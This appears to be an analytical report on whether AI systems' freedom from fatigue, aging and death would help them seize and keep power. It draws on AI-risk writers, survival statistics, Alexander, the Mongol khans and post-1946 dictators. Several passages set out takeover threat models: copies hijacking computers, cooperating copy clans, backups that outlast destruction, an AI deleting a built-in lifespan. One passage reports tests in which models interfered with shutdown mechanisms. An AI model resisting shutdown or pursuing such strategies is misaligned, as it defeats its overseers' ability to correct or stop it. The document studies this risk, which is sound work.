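# Whether freedom from fatigue, aging and death would help AI systems gain and hold power

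## What the argument claims, and how to test it

Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that AI systems would have a physical advantage over people in a long struggle for power. People tire, fall ill, grow old and die, and what they built often fails when someone else takes over. A program can run through the night, a stored copy of it is still the same after ten years, and a second machine can run it if the first is destroyed. The wider discussion of whether AI systems could take control from humans is mostly about intelligence, speed and motive, and often covers endurance in only a sentence or two.

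Spelled out, the argument has three steps:

1. Human bids for power often end early because the people behind them become exhausted, fall ill, age or die, or because succession (the passing of control from one leader to the next) fails.
2. An AI system has none of these limits.
3. An AI system could therefore sustain a bid for power that human beings could not.

A bid for power here includes winning control and keeping it. The argument assumes that an AI system would have a motive to make one, which is a separate question. Someone could accept step 1, a claim about history, and step 2, a claim about machines, and still reject the conclusion, because a bid that would have ended with a human leader's death may still be defeated a year later.

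### Four properties that the argument runs together

"It does not tire or die" is shorthand for at least four properties, and each removes a different human limit.

Tirelessness means that performance does not fall merely because the work has gone on for a long time. A tireless worker needs no sleep or rest and does not get bored or lose the will to work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brains tire after a few hours and begin to decay after a few decades, while microprocessors do neither. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, wrote that AIs can take in thousands of inputs at once "without needing sleep or losing willpower". He also retold the legend of John Henry, the American railway worker who beat a steam drill in a contest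 and died of the strain. Bostrom's remark is about hardware, and Hendrycks makes his in passing. The fact that chips do not tire is only weak evidence that an AI agent, meaning a model that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal it has been given, does not tire either. Only measurement can show whether such an agent works worse in its fiftieth hour than in its first.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, went further into how a mind might escape fatigue. He considered two kinds of digital mind: artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do all tasks about as well as a human, and uploads, which are hypothetical human minds moved into software. An upload would presumably tire as its original did. Sotala took two remedies from earlier work by Carl Shulman. Someone could delete the tired upload and start again from a snapshot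 of it in a rested state, or could edit the effects of fatigue out of its simulated brain. An AGI might never need boredom built into it at all. The snapshot has a price, since the restored mind has lost whatever it learned after the snapshot. Editing has one too: Sotala warned that a mind which alters its own motivations may end up worse at pursuing its original goals. (His section on "human handicaps", despite its name, concerns biased reasoning and has nothing on tiredness.)

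Agelessness means that the risk of dying does not rise with age. Gibson (2023) argued in *Synthesizing Methuselah* that an AGI could be ageless if it had enough resources, someone replaced its worn hardware, and it escaped serious damage. Gibson distinguished this from immortality, since an ageless AGI could still be destroyed. Tithonus in the Greek myth is the opposite case, because he could not die but kept aging.

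Gibson also came closest to stating the whole argument. He wrote that death has freed people from some of history's worst rulers, and that an AGI that seized control would not face the biological clock that limits a human dictator. He first overstated the point by supposing that an ageless dictator need not fear accidents or the anger of the oppressed, which would require invulnerability, and then narrowed it to the biological clock. He also considered whether designers should build a fixed lifespan into every AGI as a safeguard, but rejected the idea because it would harm a being that he assumes has the same moral worth as a person. This ethical objection leaves open how much a fixed lifespan would limit an AGI's power. On that question, he conceded that an AGI might delete the limit or copy itself before its time ran out.

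If an AI system has a backup, its destruction need not be final, as death by assassination, accident or illness is for a person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond the human level, includes a table of six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, two of which bear on endurance. "Substrate independence" means that an AI system can move from one computer to another, so it can outlast its hardware. "Lossless replication" means that operators can copy both its code and its memory, and can back it up, halt it and resume it at will. The other four advantages concern speed, memory and the sharing of experience, and the table does not include tirelessness. The report also says that an AI with a perfect backup might lose almost nothing by dying, but that passage is about a speculative society of AIs living in a virtual world.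 In the physical world, a backup helps only if it is out of reach of whatever destroyed the original, and if a suitable machine and someone to start it are available. An enemy who captures the data centre may have taken all three.

Many copies of a digital mind can run at once. This removes the shortage of able and loyal people, and it eases succession, because the successor can be identical to the predecessor. Sotala pointed out that a child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become productive, whereas another copy of a digital mind needs only hardware. The available hardware also limits the number of copies. On assumptions that he called relatively conservative, a mind that hijacked as many computers as the best malware authors of the time could run about 12,000 copies of itself. Copies with one shared goal, which Bostrom called a "copy clan", might also cooperate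 without the rivalries of human lieutenants, and the loss of one would hardly matter to the rest. Sotala allowed that copied uploads might get on no better than people do. Identical copies would also share their faults, so a trick that defeats one may defeat them all.

An argument that AI systems could gain power can rest on their numbers rather than their endurance. The Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. A workforce of that size would be formidable even if every copy slept eight hours a night. The post acknowledges that people could try to switch off the servers, but predicts that so large a population would find some way to protect itself. It supports this prediction with scenarios that show how this might happen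 but don't measure how likely it is.

### Which thing is supposed not to die

"The AI" may refer to several things that end in different ways.

| Unit | What it is | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy of a model, with its own working memory | The end of its task, a crash, a shutdown |
| Weights | The stored numbers that make up a trained model | The loss of every copy |
| Version | One trained model in a series, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o | Retirement by its operator, the company or person who runs it |
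| Organisation | The people, machines, money and contracts around the model | Bankruptcy, defeat, dissolution |

The claim "it does not die" is false of an instance, since many instances last only as long as one conversation. It is nearly true of the weights, but they are a file on a disk and can't pursue anything until someone runs them. A version lasts as long as its operator finds it worth running. An organisation may last for centuries, though human organisations have done that without AI. The most ambitious proposal on this subject is for an organisation, an AI-run institution meant to last millions of years.

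In a bid for power, the unit that matters is whichever one has the goal. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) discussed the same problem in law in *How to Count AIs*, since a court that wants to deter an AI agent must first know what the agent is. They argued that if all instances of a model share one set of goals, ending a single conversation does not shut the agent down, because the other instances carry on. If each conversation has its own goals, ending it ends that agent permanently. Some goals also require the agent itself to reach them. A person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it, and an AI agent with such a goal would gain nothing from the survival of its copies.

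There is little evidence about what current models treat as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies AI behaviour, in which some models interfered with a mechanism for shutting them down. Those models interfered more often when told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend concern for themselves to their copies. That is possible, but a more dramatic prompt can change a model's behaviour for other reasons. *The Artificial Self* (2026) adds the persona, or character that a model presents, to the list of candidates for what counts as the AI, and argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundary.

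What a backup has to contain depends on the choice of unit. Suppose an agent has spent three years gathering allies, money and promises. A copy of the weights restores the agent's abilities but none of that history. Genewein and colleagues had in mind a copy that includes the memory. Arbel and colleagues point out that whoever makes a copy must choose among the weights alone, the weights with their instructions, and the whole record of the work so far.

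Updating raises a different difficulty. If an operator changes an agent's weights and instructions bit by bit, it may eventually become a different agent. A corporation survives the replacement of every part because the law treats it as one actor. No such rule exists for an AI agent, and a new version with other aims would be a successor, much as a new ruler succeeds an old one. Hendrycks's own argument is hard to reconcile with the picture of one undying agent, because he expects AI systems to replace one another very fast, with the least constrained drifting furthest from their designers' intentions. If so, AI as a whole persists, but any particular aim may be short-lived. Gradual change in the aims of a person, institution or AI system is called value drift.

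### Hazard rates and competing risks

Whether endurance would matter depends on what ends human projects, and statisticians have standard tools for that question. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something still going (a reign, a firm, an attempt at a task) ends. If the hazard rate has a constant value h, the probability that the thing is still going after a time t is

S(t) = exp(−ht).

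The half-life, the time after which half of a group has ended, is then about 0.69/h at every age. Agelessness can be defined exactly as having this constant half-life. An ageless ruler can still be destroyed, and if that risk is a constant 1% a year, its half-life is 69 years.

Competing risks are independent ways in which the same thing can end, so removing one leaves the others. Their hazard rates add up. Suppose a project needs 30 years and faces a yearly risk of 3% from the illness or death of its leader and 5% from defeat or overthrow. The total is 8% a year, so the project survives with probability exp(−0.08 × 30), or 9%. If the leader could not fall ill or die, the probability would be exp(−0.05 × 30), or 22%. The chance of success would more than double, but the project would still fail nearly four times in five.

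The result changes a good deal with the size of the other risk:

| Yearly risk of defeat or overthrow | 30-year survival with a 3% risk of illness and death | 30-year survival without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 74% |
| 5% | 9% | 22% |
| 15% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Removing illness and death multiplies the chance of survival by about 2.5 in every row. That makes a secure regime likely to survive when it would otherwise probably fail, but it barely raises an embattled regime's already tiny chance. The advantage is therefore greatest for a ruler, human or AI, who has already dealt with most rivals, and it helps more with holding power than with winning it.

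Historical records seldom give hazard rates, but they often say why a project ended. If hazard rates are constant, the share of endings due to one cause equals that cause's share of the total hazard. In the example, illness and death cause three endings in eight. Removing a cause with share p multiplies the average duration by 1/(1 − p), so removing illness and death raises the average from 12.5 years to 20. If the leader's death caused only one ending in ten, removing it would lengthen the average project by about 11%.

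The calculation makes simplifications that can mislead in both directions. Human mortality climbs steeply with age, so a flat 3% is too high for a ruler of forty and too low for one of eighty. The risks of death and overthrow are also not fully independent. A visibly ill ruler is more likely to face a coup, so frailty contributes to some endings that look like overthrow. Removing the risk of death might also raise the risk of overthrow, because rivals who would have waited for an old ruler to die have no reason to wait for one who never will. The calculation captures only some effects of fatigue. An army becoming too tired to march further counts as an ending, but a tired staff working slowly doesn't show up on a survival curve, so a comparison with AI agents has to look at the quality of the work as well as its duration.

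Step 1 also compares an AI system with individual people, but most serious bids for power come from groups. Sotala discussed an argument by James Bach that corporations, governments and churches are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AGI would add to their power without changing its nature. Sotala answered that organisations become less efficient as they grow and that smaller interest groups within them tend to capture their goals. Neither weakness comes from fatigue or death. If organisations fail mainly for such reasons, freedom from death would do little to reduce their risk of failure, and the case for an AI advantage would have to rest on cooperation between copies.

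An AI system also faces risks of its own, which should be added to the total. Its hardware can fail, its operator can pause it, and a newer version can replace it. If these risks came to 3% a year in the example, they would exactly cancel the gain and return the 30-year survival rate to 9%. If they came to 1% a year, the survival rate would be 17%.

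## Two conquests that stopped: Alexander and the Mongols

Alexander the Great and the Mongol khans are often cited as conquerors whom only mortality could stop. Alexander became king of Macedon, north of Greece, in 336 BC at the age of 20, invaded the Persian Empire two years later and reached the Punjab in less than a decade. The Mongols overran much of Hungary in 1241 and left the next spring, a few months after their ruler died in Mongolia. The evidence that human frailty stopped these conquests is more mixed than popular accounts suggest, and some of the frailty was in the followers rather than the leader.

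### The army that would not cross the river

In the summer of 326 BC Alexander's army reached the Hyphasis, a river in the Punjab now called the Beas. The fullest surviving account is *The Anabasis of Alexander* by Arrian, a Greek of the second century AD who relied mainly on the lost histories of two men who had served under Alexander. Reports that the land beyond the river was fertile, and that its people had far more elephants than other Indians, made Alexander eager to advance. His men had been at war for eight years and were losing heart. They held meetings around the camp, where the milder ones complained about their lot and the others declared that they would go no further even if he led the way.

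Alexander called his officers together and argued that stopping was dangerous, because the peoples they had not yet conquered might stir the others to revolt. After a long silence, an officer named Coenus answered for the men. He said that few of those who had set out were left. Some had died in battle, wounds had disabled others, and disease had killed even more. The survivors were physically weaker than before and far more worn out in spirit, and they longed to see their parents, wives and children. Ancient historians composed speeches freely, so this is not an exact record of what was said, but the complaints are all plausible.

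According to Arrian, Alexander angrily announced that he would advance with volunteers only, then shut himself in his tent for three days and waited for the soldiers to change their minds. They stayed silent. He offered sacrifice for the crossing, but the omens were bad, and he told the army it would turn back.

Alexander's soldiers were exhausted, though he was not. A leader who needed no sleep and could not die might have stayed in his tent longer, but with the same followers he would still have turned back. An AI system that worked through people, by paying, persuading or threatening them, would face the same limit in whatever work they did. It would avoid that limit only if machines or copies of itself could replace those people.

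Fear also contributed to the army's refusal to go on. In chapter 62 of his *Life of Alexander*, Plutarch wrote that the men had struggled to beat Porus, a local king with 20,000 infantry and 2,000 cavalry, and then heard that 200,000 infantry, 80,000 cavalry, 8,000 chariots and 6,000 war elephants were waiting across the Ganges. Plutarch has them refuse to cross that river, although it lies well to the east of the Hyphasis. The figures may be inflated, but the soldiers had no way to check them. A rested army might also have refused, and tireless machines would have faced the same odds.

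There may not have been a mutiny at all. A forum post, *Did Alexander CONTRIVE the mutiny at the Hyphasis?*, reports the historian Spann's argument that Alexander gave no order to advance, so nobody refused one, and that he did not want to go further himself. If Spann was right, exhaustion explains even less of the halt. The Cambridge historian Paul Cartledge, whom Jonny Wilkes interviewed in *Alternate history* (2020), treated the refusal as real. He said Alexander tried threats, shame and promises, and clearly could not go on when all of them failed.

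Coenus had also suggested that Alexander go home, raise an army of fresh young men and start again. Alexander later did something similar without going home. Within two years, 30,000 young men from the conquered provinces, trained and armed in the Macedonian way, had joined him. Another 20,000 Persians reached Babylon in 323 BC. He sent about 10,000 worn-out Macedonians home, though only after a real mutiny at Opis, on the Tigris, where the veterans took the discharge of unfit men as an insult. So a human commander could replace tired followers with fresh ones. The process was slow and caused resentment, but by 323 BC Alexander had an army ready for another war.

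### The wound, the fever and the missing heir

Alexander nearly died in the winter after the Hyphasis. While attacking a fortress of the Mallians, another people of the Punjab, he thought the men with the ladders were too slow, so he climbed the wall himself and jumped down inside with almost nobody beside him. An arrow went through his breastplate into his chest, and he fainted from loss of blood.

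A rumour reached the main camp that Alexander was dead. The soldiers could not think who would lead them, since many officers seemed equal in rank and merit, and they expected the conquered peoples to revolt. When a letter arrived from him, most of them suspected that his generals had forged it. Even when his ship approached the camp, they thought it was carrying his corpse, until he stretched out his hand to them. The enterprise evidently depended on one man. Some of his friends reproached him for running risks that belonged to a private soldier. They had a point, because he created much of the danger to his life himself, and being more cautious would have been a simpler safeguard than being immortal.

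In June 323 BC Alexander fell ill at Babylon after two long drinking parties. A court diary recorded the illness day by day. He bathed, sacrificed and gave his officers instructions for an invasion of Arabia, with the army to march on the fourth day and the fleet to sail on the fifth. He kept giving orders as his fever worsened, until he could no longer speak. He died at 32, after reigning for twelve years and eight months.

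Nobody knows what Alexander's illness was. Rumours of poison began early, and if they were true, his death counts as overthrow rather than illness. Agelessness would not have saved him in either case, because he was only 32. He would have needed a backup copy of himself. His death stopped the Arabian expedition, which was days from departure when his generals abandoned it.

When Alexander sent his veterans home from Opis under Craterus, who was in poor health, he appointed Polyperchon as second in command in case Craterus died on the way. He made no comparable provision for the throne. When Alexander died, his wife Roxana was pregnant, and his half-brother Arrhidaeus was an adult, but ancient writers describe Arrhidaeus as mentally unfit to rule. The infantry wanted Arrhidaeus as king, while Perdiccas, the leading general, wanted to wait for the child. They agreed to make both of them king,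 with Perdiccas in charge. Within about three years, Perdiccas's officers had murdered him.

The wars that followed, known as the wars of the Diadochi (Greek for "successors"), lasted until 281 BC. Alexander's mother had Arrhidaeus killed in 317 BC. Cassander, who then controlled Macedon, had Roxana's son killed about seven years later. Three large kingdoms eventually emerged, in Egypt, western Asia and Macedon.

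Identical copies of a ruler are supposed to prevent this kind of failure. But the same wars are poor evidence that a longer life would have been enough to prevent it. Antigonus, who came closest to reuniting the empire, was about 80 when he died in battle in 301 BC. Lysimachus and Seleucus were nearly as old when they fought each other twenty years later. Lysimachus died in the battle, and an assassin killed Seleucus within months. Perdiccas, Craterus and Eumenes also died by violence, whereas Antipater, Cassander and Ptolemy died of illness or old age. Antigonus and Seleucus had decades to win, but their rivals had comparable armies, and a cure for old age would have kept those rivals alive too.

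Cartledge told Wilkes he thought the empire would have broken up or been stolen however long Alexander lived. But if Alexander had lived to name and prepare an heir, Cartledge said, he would have prevented the wars that began almost as soon as he died. This is one historian's judgement about a hypothetical. If it is right, Alexander's early death determined when and how the empire broke up, but the break-up itself had other causes. Macedonian rule also outlasted the empire. Ptolemy's descendants, for example, held Egypt for almost three centuries.

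### Livy's many generals and Toynbee's old king

People have asked since antiquity what Alexander would have achieved if he had lived longer. The Roman historian Livy, writing under Augustus some three centuries after Alexander's death, broke off his narrative in book 9 of *Ab urbe condita*, his history of Rome, to ask whether Rome would have beaten Alexander. He thought Alexander's reputation had benefited from an early death, because he died before his luck could change. Livy pointed out that Cyrus of Persia and the Roman general Pompey were exposed to defeat because they lived longer.

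Livy then named eleven Romans of the period whom he considered Alexander's equals. Any of them could die without endangering the state, he argued, while "the Macedonians had only one Alexander", who was liable to accidents and willingly put himself in danger. Rome could also replace its soldiers, since it could raise ten legions and often had four or five armies in the field at once.

He openly acknowledged this system's drawbacks. The consuls, Rome's two chief magistrates, served for no more than a year, and some dictators, whom Rome appointed in emergencies, served for only ten or twenty days. A general's term might run out in the middle of an important operation. His successor inherited his mistakes and sometimes an army of raw recruits. Jealous or reckless colleagues ruined good plans. A king had none of these troubles and could choose when to act.

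Livy was a patriot arguing about a war that never took place, and his list of Alexander's equals is generous. But something like a test came about forty years after Alexander's death, when his relative Pyrrhus, king of Epirus and a gifted general, invaded Italy. Pyrrhus beat two Roman armies, in 280 and 279 BC. Rome raised new ones under new consuls, and in 275 BC he gave up and left Italy, still alive and in command. The Romans outlasted him by replacing their soldiers and commanders, which supports the view that organisations already have much of the endurance claimed for AI.

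The chapter *I Want to Be Great Too* connects Livy's list of handicaps with his own day. Under Augustus, the old republic's handicaps were gone, and Rome could combine the cohesion of one-man rule with Roman values. A group of AI copies with a shared aim would be a more extreme version of this combination, with the continuity of a king and commanders as replaceable as consuls. Unlike the copies, however, Livy's eleven generals were different men, so an enemy who had learned to beat one still had to learn to beat the next.

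The British historian Arnold Toynbee wrote an essay in which Alexander recovers. *If Alexander the Great had Lived On*, an entry in the alternate-history catalogue Uchronia, dates it to 1969. In the essay, Alexander takes his doctors' advice, makes the Phoenicians his navy, conquers Carthage, allies with Rome, and conquers India and the Chinese state of Qin. He dies in 287 BC, at about 69.

An anonymous blog post, *If Alexander the Great had lived on 69* (2013), summarizes Toynbee's scenario. The illness leaves Alexander a calmer man, and he entrusts the government to three able officers while he campaigns. He raises a new army of mercenaries for India. His competent heir improves the administration and founds a university, and in about 1930 Alexander LXXXVI is on the throne of a peaceful world state. So besides another 36 years of life, Toynbee gave Alexander a better temper, fresh soldiers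 and a line of more than eighty kings without a ruinous quarrel over the succession.

Cartledge agreed that Arabia would have come next and that Carthage might have tempted Alexander. But he called Alexander a better conqueror than administrator, citing Harpalus, a childhood friend whom Alexander made treasurer, sacked and reappointed, and who then ran off with a large part of the treasure. Livy's point about luck also applies. Suppose, for illustration, that a general runs a 3% risk of ruinous defeat each year. He has a 67% chance of getting through 13 years, but only a 33% chance of getting through another 36. At any similar rate, an unbeaten record over a short career is weak evidence that a general would stay unbeaten over a long one.

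### Why the Mongols left Hungary

The founder of the Mongol Empire, Chinggis (or Genghis) Khan, died in 1227, but his death caused only a brief lull. His son Ögedei, who reigned from 1229 to 1241, launched new campaigns and finished conquering north China. The best-known environmental explanation of why the Mongols later withdrew from Hungary comes from Büntgen and Di Cosmo (2016), in *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242*.

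Ögedei also sent an army west under his nephew Batu and the general Subutai. It destroyed the Hungarian royal army at Muhi in April 1241 and crossed the frozen Danube the following winter. Ögedei died in Mongolia in December 1241. In the spring of 1242 the army left Hungary and did not come back.

The best evidence that the Mongols withdrew because Ögedei died comes from John of Plano Carpini, a Franciscan friar whom the pope sent to them in 1245. He was at the Mongol court the next year, when Ögedei's son Güyük took the throne, and he met people in a position to know. Carpini wrote that someone had poisoned Ögedei while the army was in Hungary and that the army withdrew as a result. His account also fits the Mongol custom that princes of the ruling family gathered to choose a new khan. But he was reporting what others told him four years after the event, and a ruler's death is a more flattering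 explanation for a retreat than most others.

Rashid al-Din, a minister and historian in Mongol-ruled Persia, wrote about sixty years after the withdrawal that the princes in the west did not yet know of the death when they turned back. Hungary is about 6,000 km from central Mongolia in a straight line, and the riders had roughly a hundred days. Allowing for detours, they needed to cover 70 or 80 km a day, well within the reach of the Mongol relay post. The news could therefore have arrived in time, though the distances cannot show that it did.

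Batu's next moves fit poorly with the simplest version of Carpini's story. He stopped on the lower Volga and never attended the election, which took place only in 1246. Ögedei's death may still have prompted the withdrawal, even if Batu never intended to go to the election. He and Güyük were enemies, so he had good reason to keep his army close during a disputed succession.

Other explanations give the khan's death little or no role. Büntgen and Di Cosmo combined tree rings with written records and found warm, dry summers from 1238 to 1241, followed by a cold, wet start to 1242. They argue that meltwater flooded the low-lying Hungarian plain, leaving the ground too muddy for the Mongols and too little grass for their horses. Critics replied in the same journal that the Mongols had arrived at the end of a severe drought, so the spring rain would have improved the pasture. They added that the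 Mongol command later stationed its main forces around the Volga delta, which is also marshy.

The disagreement is about what effect the rain had, not whether it fell, and tree rings cannot show why a commander gave an order. The Swiss research institute WSL publicised the work under the confident title *How climate forced the Mongols to leave Hungary in 1242*, but the text cautions against explaining historical events by a single cause.

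Fortifications may also explain the withdrawal. The Mongols had destroyed towns and villages across the plain, but several stone strongholds, including the citadel of Esztergom, held out. Capturing them one by one would have used up time, men and fodder. *Contextualizing the Mongol Invasion of Hungary in 1241–42*, a 2018 article that draws on recent archaeology, still treats the withdrawal as a mystery that needs an alternative explanation. Some historians also doubt that the Mongols meant to stay at all, since a campaign to punish the Hungarian king could have ended when it did without having failed.

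These causes can act together. A commander short of grass and facing castles he could not quickly take would have found his ruler's death a good time to leave. But if Ögedei's death had been the only reason for the withdrawal, the Mongols could have resumed the conquest once they had a new khan. They had one in 1246 and another in 1251, but did not invade Hungary again until 1285. By then the Hungarians had built many more stone castles, and they drove the invaders out. An immortal Ögedei might have kept the army in Hungary for another season, but he could not have relieved any shortage of grass.

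### When other khans died

The Mongols lost four rulers in just over thirty years, which allows a comparison within one empire.

| Death | Succession | The conquests afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chinggis, 1227 | Ögedei, his chosen heir, from 1229 | A brief lull, then the rest of north China |
| Ögedei, 1241 | His widow as regent, then their son Güyük from 1246 | Withdrawal from Hungary, for disputed reasons |
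| Güyük, 1248 | His widow as regent, then his cousin Möngke from 1251 | A purge of rivals, then new campaigns in the Middle East and China |
| Möngke, 1259 | His brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke both claimed the throne | Withdrawal of most of the army from Syria, and civil war until 1264 |

Möngke's death is the clearest case of a death damaging the empire. He died in August 1259 while besieging a fortress in south-west China, probably of disease, though some accounts mention a wound. Another brother, Hülegü, had taken Baghdad the year before and was advancing on Syria. He captured Aleppo in January 1260, then led most of his army back east, leaving a much smaller force behind. In September the Mamluks, the rulers of Egypt, destroyed that force at Ain Jalut in Palestine.

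The khan's death is a more plausible explanation here than in Hungary, because the news had ample time to arrive and Hülegü had a stake in which of his brothers won the succession. But in a 1262 letter to the king of France, Hülegü attributed the withdrawal to the summer heat and the exhaustion of fodder. As in Hungary, a shortage of grass is a serious alternative explanation.

The civil war was harder to recover from. Kublai broke off his campaign in southern China to fight for the throne. From 1262 Hülegü was also at war with Berke, Batu's brother and the ruler of the western Mongols. Kublai eventually returned to southern China and completed its conquest in 1279, so the death delayed the Mongols there by up to twenty years. They never gained a lasting hold on Syria.

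A ruler's death did the least harm when he had settled the succession. Chinggis had named Ögedei in his lifetime and the family accepted the choice, whereas Möngke left two ambitious brothers, each with an army. Güyük's death in 1248 may even have helped the empire. He was marching west when he died, and many historians suspect he was on his way to attack Batu. If so, a longer life would have brought on a civil war.

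### Cases chosen because they stopped

Alexander and the Mongols come up in discussions of mortality because their conquests broke off dramatically. That makes them a poor guide to how often death ends a conquest. Suppose 10 of 100 conquests ended because the leader died and 90 ended for other reasons. If later writers retell 8 of the 10, because a sudden death makes a good story, but only 8 of the 90, then half of the famous conquests will have ended in the leader's death. A reader who assumed the same was true of all conquests would conclude that removing death would double their average length, when it would actually increase it by 11%.

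Conquests that continued after a leader's death are less striking than those that stopped, and Alexander's own is an example. His father Philip planned the invasion of Persia but was assassinated in 336 BC, just before he could begin it. Alexander took over at 20 and probably went further than Philip would have. The Arab conquests began in earnest after Muhammad's death in 632 and continued under his successors, although assassins killed three of the first four.

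Selection can also hide deaths that did matter. A would-be conqueror who died of fever at 20, before his first campaign, left no story to retell, and nobody can count such people. Two famous cases can therefore prove that a death can stop an expedition or split an empire, but estimating the share of endings that death accounts for requires a sample that includes unremarkable cases too. This is possible for modern dictators, because researchers have recorded their exits from office whether or not anyone remembers them.

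## Dictators since 1946: how much death in office changes

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession did much to soften the harshest regimes of the twentieth century. In a book chapter preview posted on Econlib (2005), he observed that the main totalitarian states did not last very long. Nazi Germany fell to military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died in 1953, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

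Caplan's explanation is that a totalitarian state cannot easily produce successors who believe in it as firmly as its founders did. While freer countries exist, it has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what they see abroad weakens their faith. A ruler who never aged would not need a successor, so Caplan regarded any technology that helps solve the succession problem as a great danger. He put the chance of perpetual totalitarianism within the next 1,000 years at 5%, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The organisation considers the risk much lower, though a newer version of the profile warns that a regime could use AI systems, which do not die, to stay in place for millennia.

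Caplan was bolder about Stalin, who had a programme to extend his own life. According to podcast notes from 80,000 Hours (2018), he saw an 80% chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if the programme had succeeded, which would have meant another 65 years in power. If the risk was the same every year, this estimate implies that Stalin had only about a 0.34% chance per year of losing power for any reason other than aging.

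### Four more years

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagreed with Caplan in that episode. He had used political scientists' databases of national leaders to model how long authoritarian rulers would stay in power if they did not age. Their average time in power, roughly twelve years, rose by about four. Sandberg said that relatively few dictators die of natural causes and that most are removed by powerful people around them who want the job.

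He used a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for estimating how much a trait raises or lowers the risk that something ends. With age as the only trait, the risk to a ruler who has been in office for t years is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β × age).

Here h₀(t) is the part of the risk that depends only on time in office, and β measures the effect of age. Each time a ruler loses power, the method compares his age with the ages of others who lasted just as long and stayed in office. If the ones who fall tend to be older, β is positive. If each year of age raised the risk by 3%, for example, a 70-year-old in his tenth year of power would run about 2.4 times the risk of a 40-year-old in his tenth year. The model is called "proportional" because it assumes this ratio is the same in every year of a reign. With an estimate of β, a researcher can hold every ruler's age constant and recalculate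 how long each would last.

A ruler gets a year older with each year in office, so the estimate of β has to come from comparing rulers who took power at different ages. Someone who takes over at 65 has often climbed through a party, while a 35-year-old is more likely to be an officer who led a coup, so the estimate may mix the effects of these careers with those of age. Sandberg described the work only in outline, without a margin of error, and does not seem to have published it, so his figure of four years is a rough estimate that outsiders cannot check.

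If they are about right, aging accounts for about a quarter of the risk of losing power. Assuming a constant yearly risk, an average reign of 12 years means a risk of 1/12, or 8.3%, a year. An average of 16 years without aging means 1/16, or 6.3%. That remaining risk, about three quarters of the total, comes from rivals, rebels, foreign armies and everything else.

Hazards are not constant in practice, however. Sandberg said that a new dictator runs a high risk because he has many enemies, that the risk falls as he gets rid of them, and that it later creeps up again, partly because he is aging. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, provide evidence for the same pattern. The two political scientists studied all 79 dictators who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They summarised the results in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*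 (2016): those who died had ruled for 16 years on average, against seven for those who left in other ways. If both risks were constant, the two averages would be equal, because deaths and overthrows would occur in the same proportion in every year of a reign. Overthrow evidently comes early and death comes late. (If a quarter of all dictators died in office, these figures would give an overall average of about nine years, so Sandberg's twelve probably refers to a more entrenched group.)

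Aging should therefore matter more for rulers who have already lasted a long time. In *After Putin*, Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) examined how such rulers, excluding monarchs, left office after the Cold War. They call a ruler personalist if he has concentrated power in his own hands instead of sharing it with a party, a royal family or a military junta.

| Dictators in power for 20 years or more | Share of exits by death in office | Remaining time in power without those deaths |
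|---|---|---|
| All | 31% | 1.4 times as long |
| Personalist | 40% | 1.7 times as long |
| Personalist and aged 65 or over | 50% | Twice as long |

The last column is approximate because it applies the formula 1/(1 − p) from the first section and assumes constant hazards from that point on. Revolts removed 24% of all long-time rulers and coups removed 10%. Agelessness might double the time an old, entrenched dictator has left in office, but half of such dictators leave for other reasons.

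These figures also allow a rough check on Caplan's 80% estimate. The personalist rulers aged 65 or over ended up with 36 years in power on average, which is at most 16 years beyond the twenty-year mark. That suggests a total risk of losing power of about 6% a year, of which half, or 3%, came from causes other than natural death. At that rate, an unaging Stalin would have had about a 13% chance of lasting another 65 years. Stalin had killed most of his potential rivals and may have been much safer than the typical long-time ruler, but he would have to have been about nine times as safe for Caplan's estimate to be right.

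In *The Case Against Eternal Life*, a 2025 conference paper, Nyrup found that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. He compared three explanations and found the most support for two: medicine keeps dictators alive longer, and they have become better at avoiding removal. A later age at taking power explained less. The medical gains are a mild version of the freedom from aging and death that this report considers. As dictators get better at avoiding removal, death also makes up a larger share of their remaining risk of losing power.

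Nyrup linked older dictators to slower growth, more repression and more international conflict. If physical decline causes these problems, an ageless ruler would avoid them. But long tenure also causes problems. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue that long-time personalist rulers lose touch with the public, make mistakes and surround themselves with people who tell them what they want to hear. An AI system that depended on frightened subordinates for information could have the same trouble after forty years in power, even if its hardware still worked well.

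### The rulers an average hides

Caplan feared a regime that lasts for centuries, and an average gain of four years is little evidence about whether that could happen. A few rulers might be so secure that, without aging, nobody would ever remove them. Historians could hardly identify such rulers from the records, because all of them died before they had ruled long enough to show how secure they were.

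Suppose that two dictators in every hundred face a risk of overthrow of only 0.1% a year. The probability that both would avoid overthrow for 30 years is 94%. It would still be 55% if their risk were 1% a year, so a historian who saw two unbroken reigns could not tell which figure was right. But if dictators did not age, it would take nearly 700 years for half of those at the lower risk to be overthrown, compared with 69 years at the higher risk. No analysis of reigns that ended within a human lifetime can determine which risk these dictators face.

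A small share of dictators who can't be removed would also matter more over time. If each new dictator has a 2% chance of being impossible to remove, and the others last 16 years on average, a country that always replaces one dictator with another has about a 12% chance of getting stuck with one within a century and nearly a 50% chance within five centuries.

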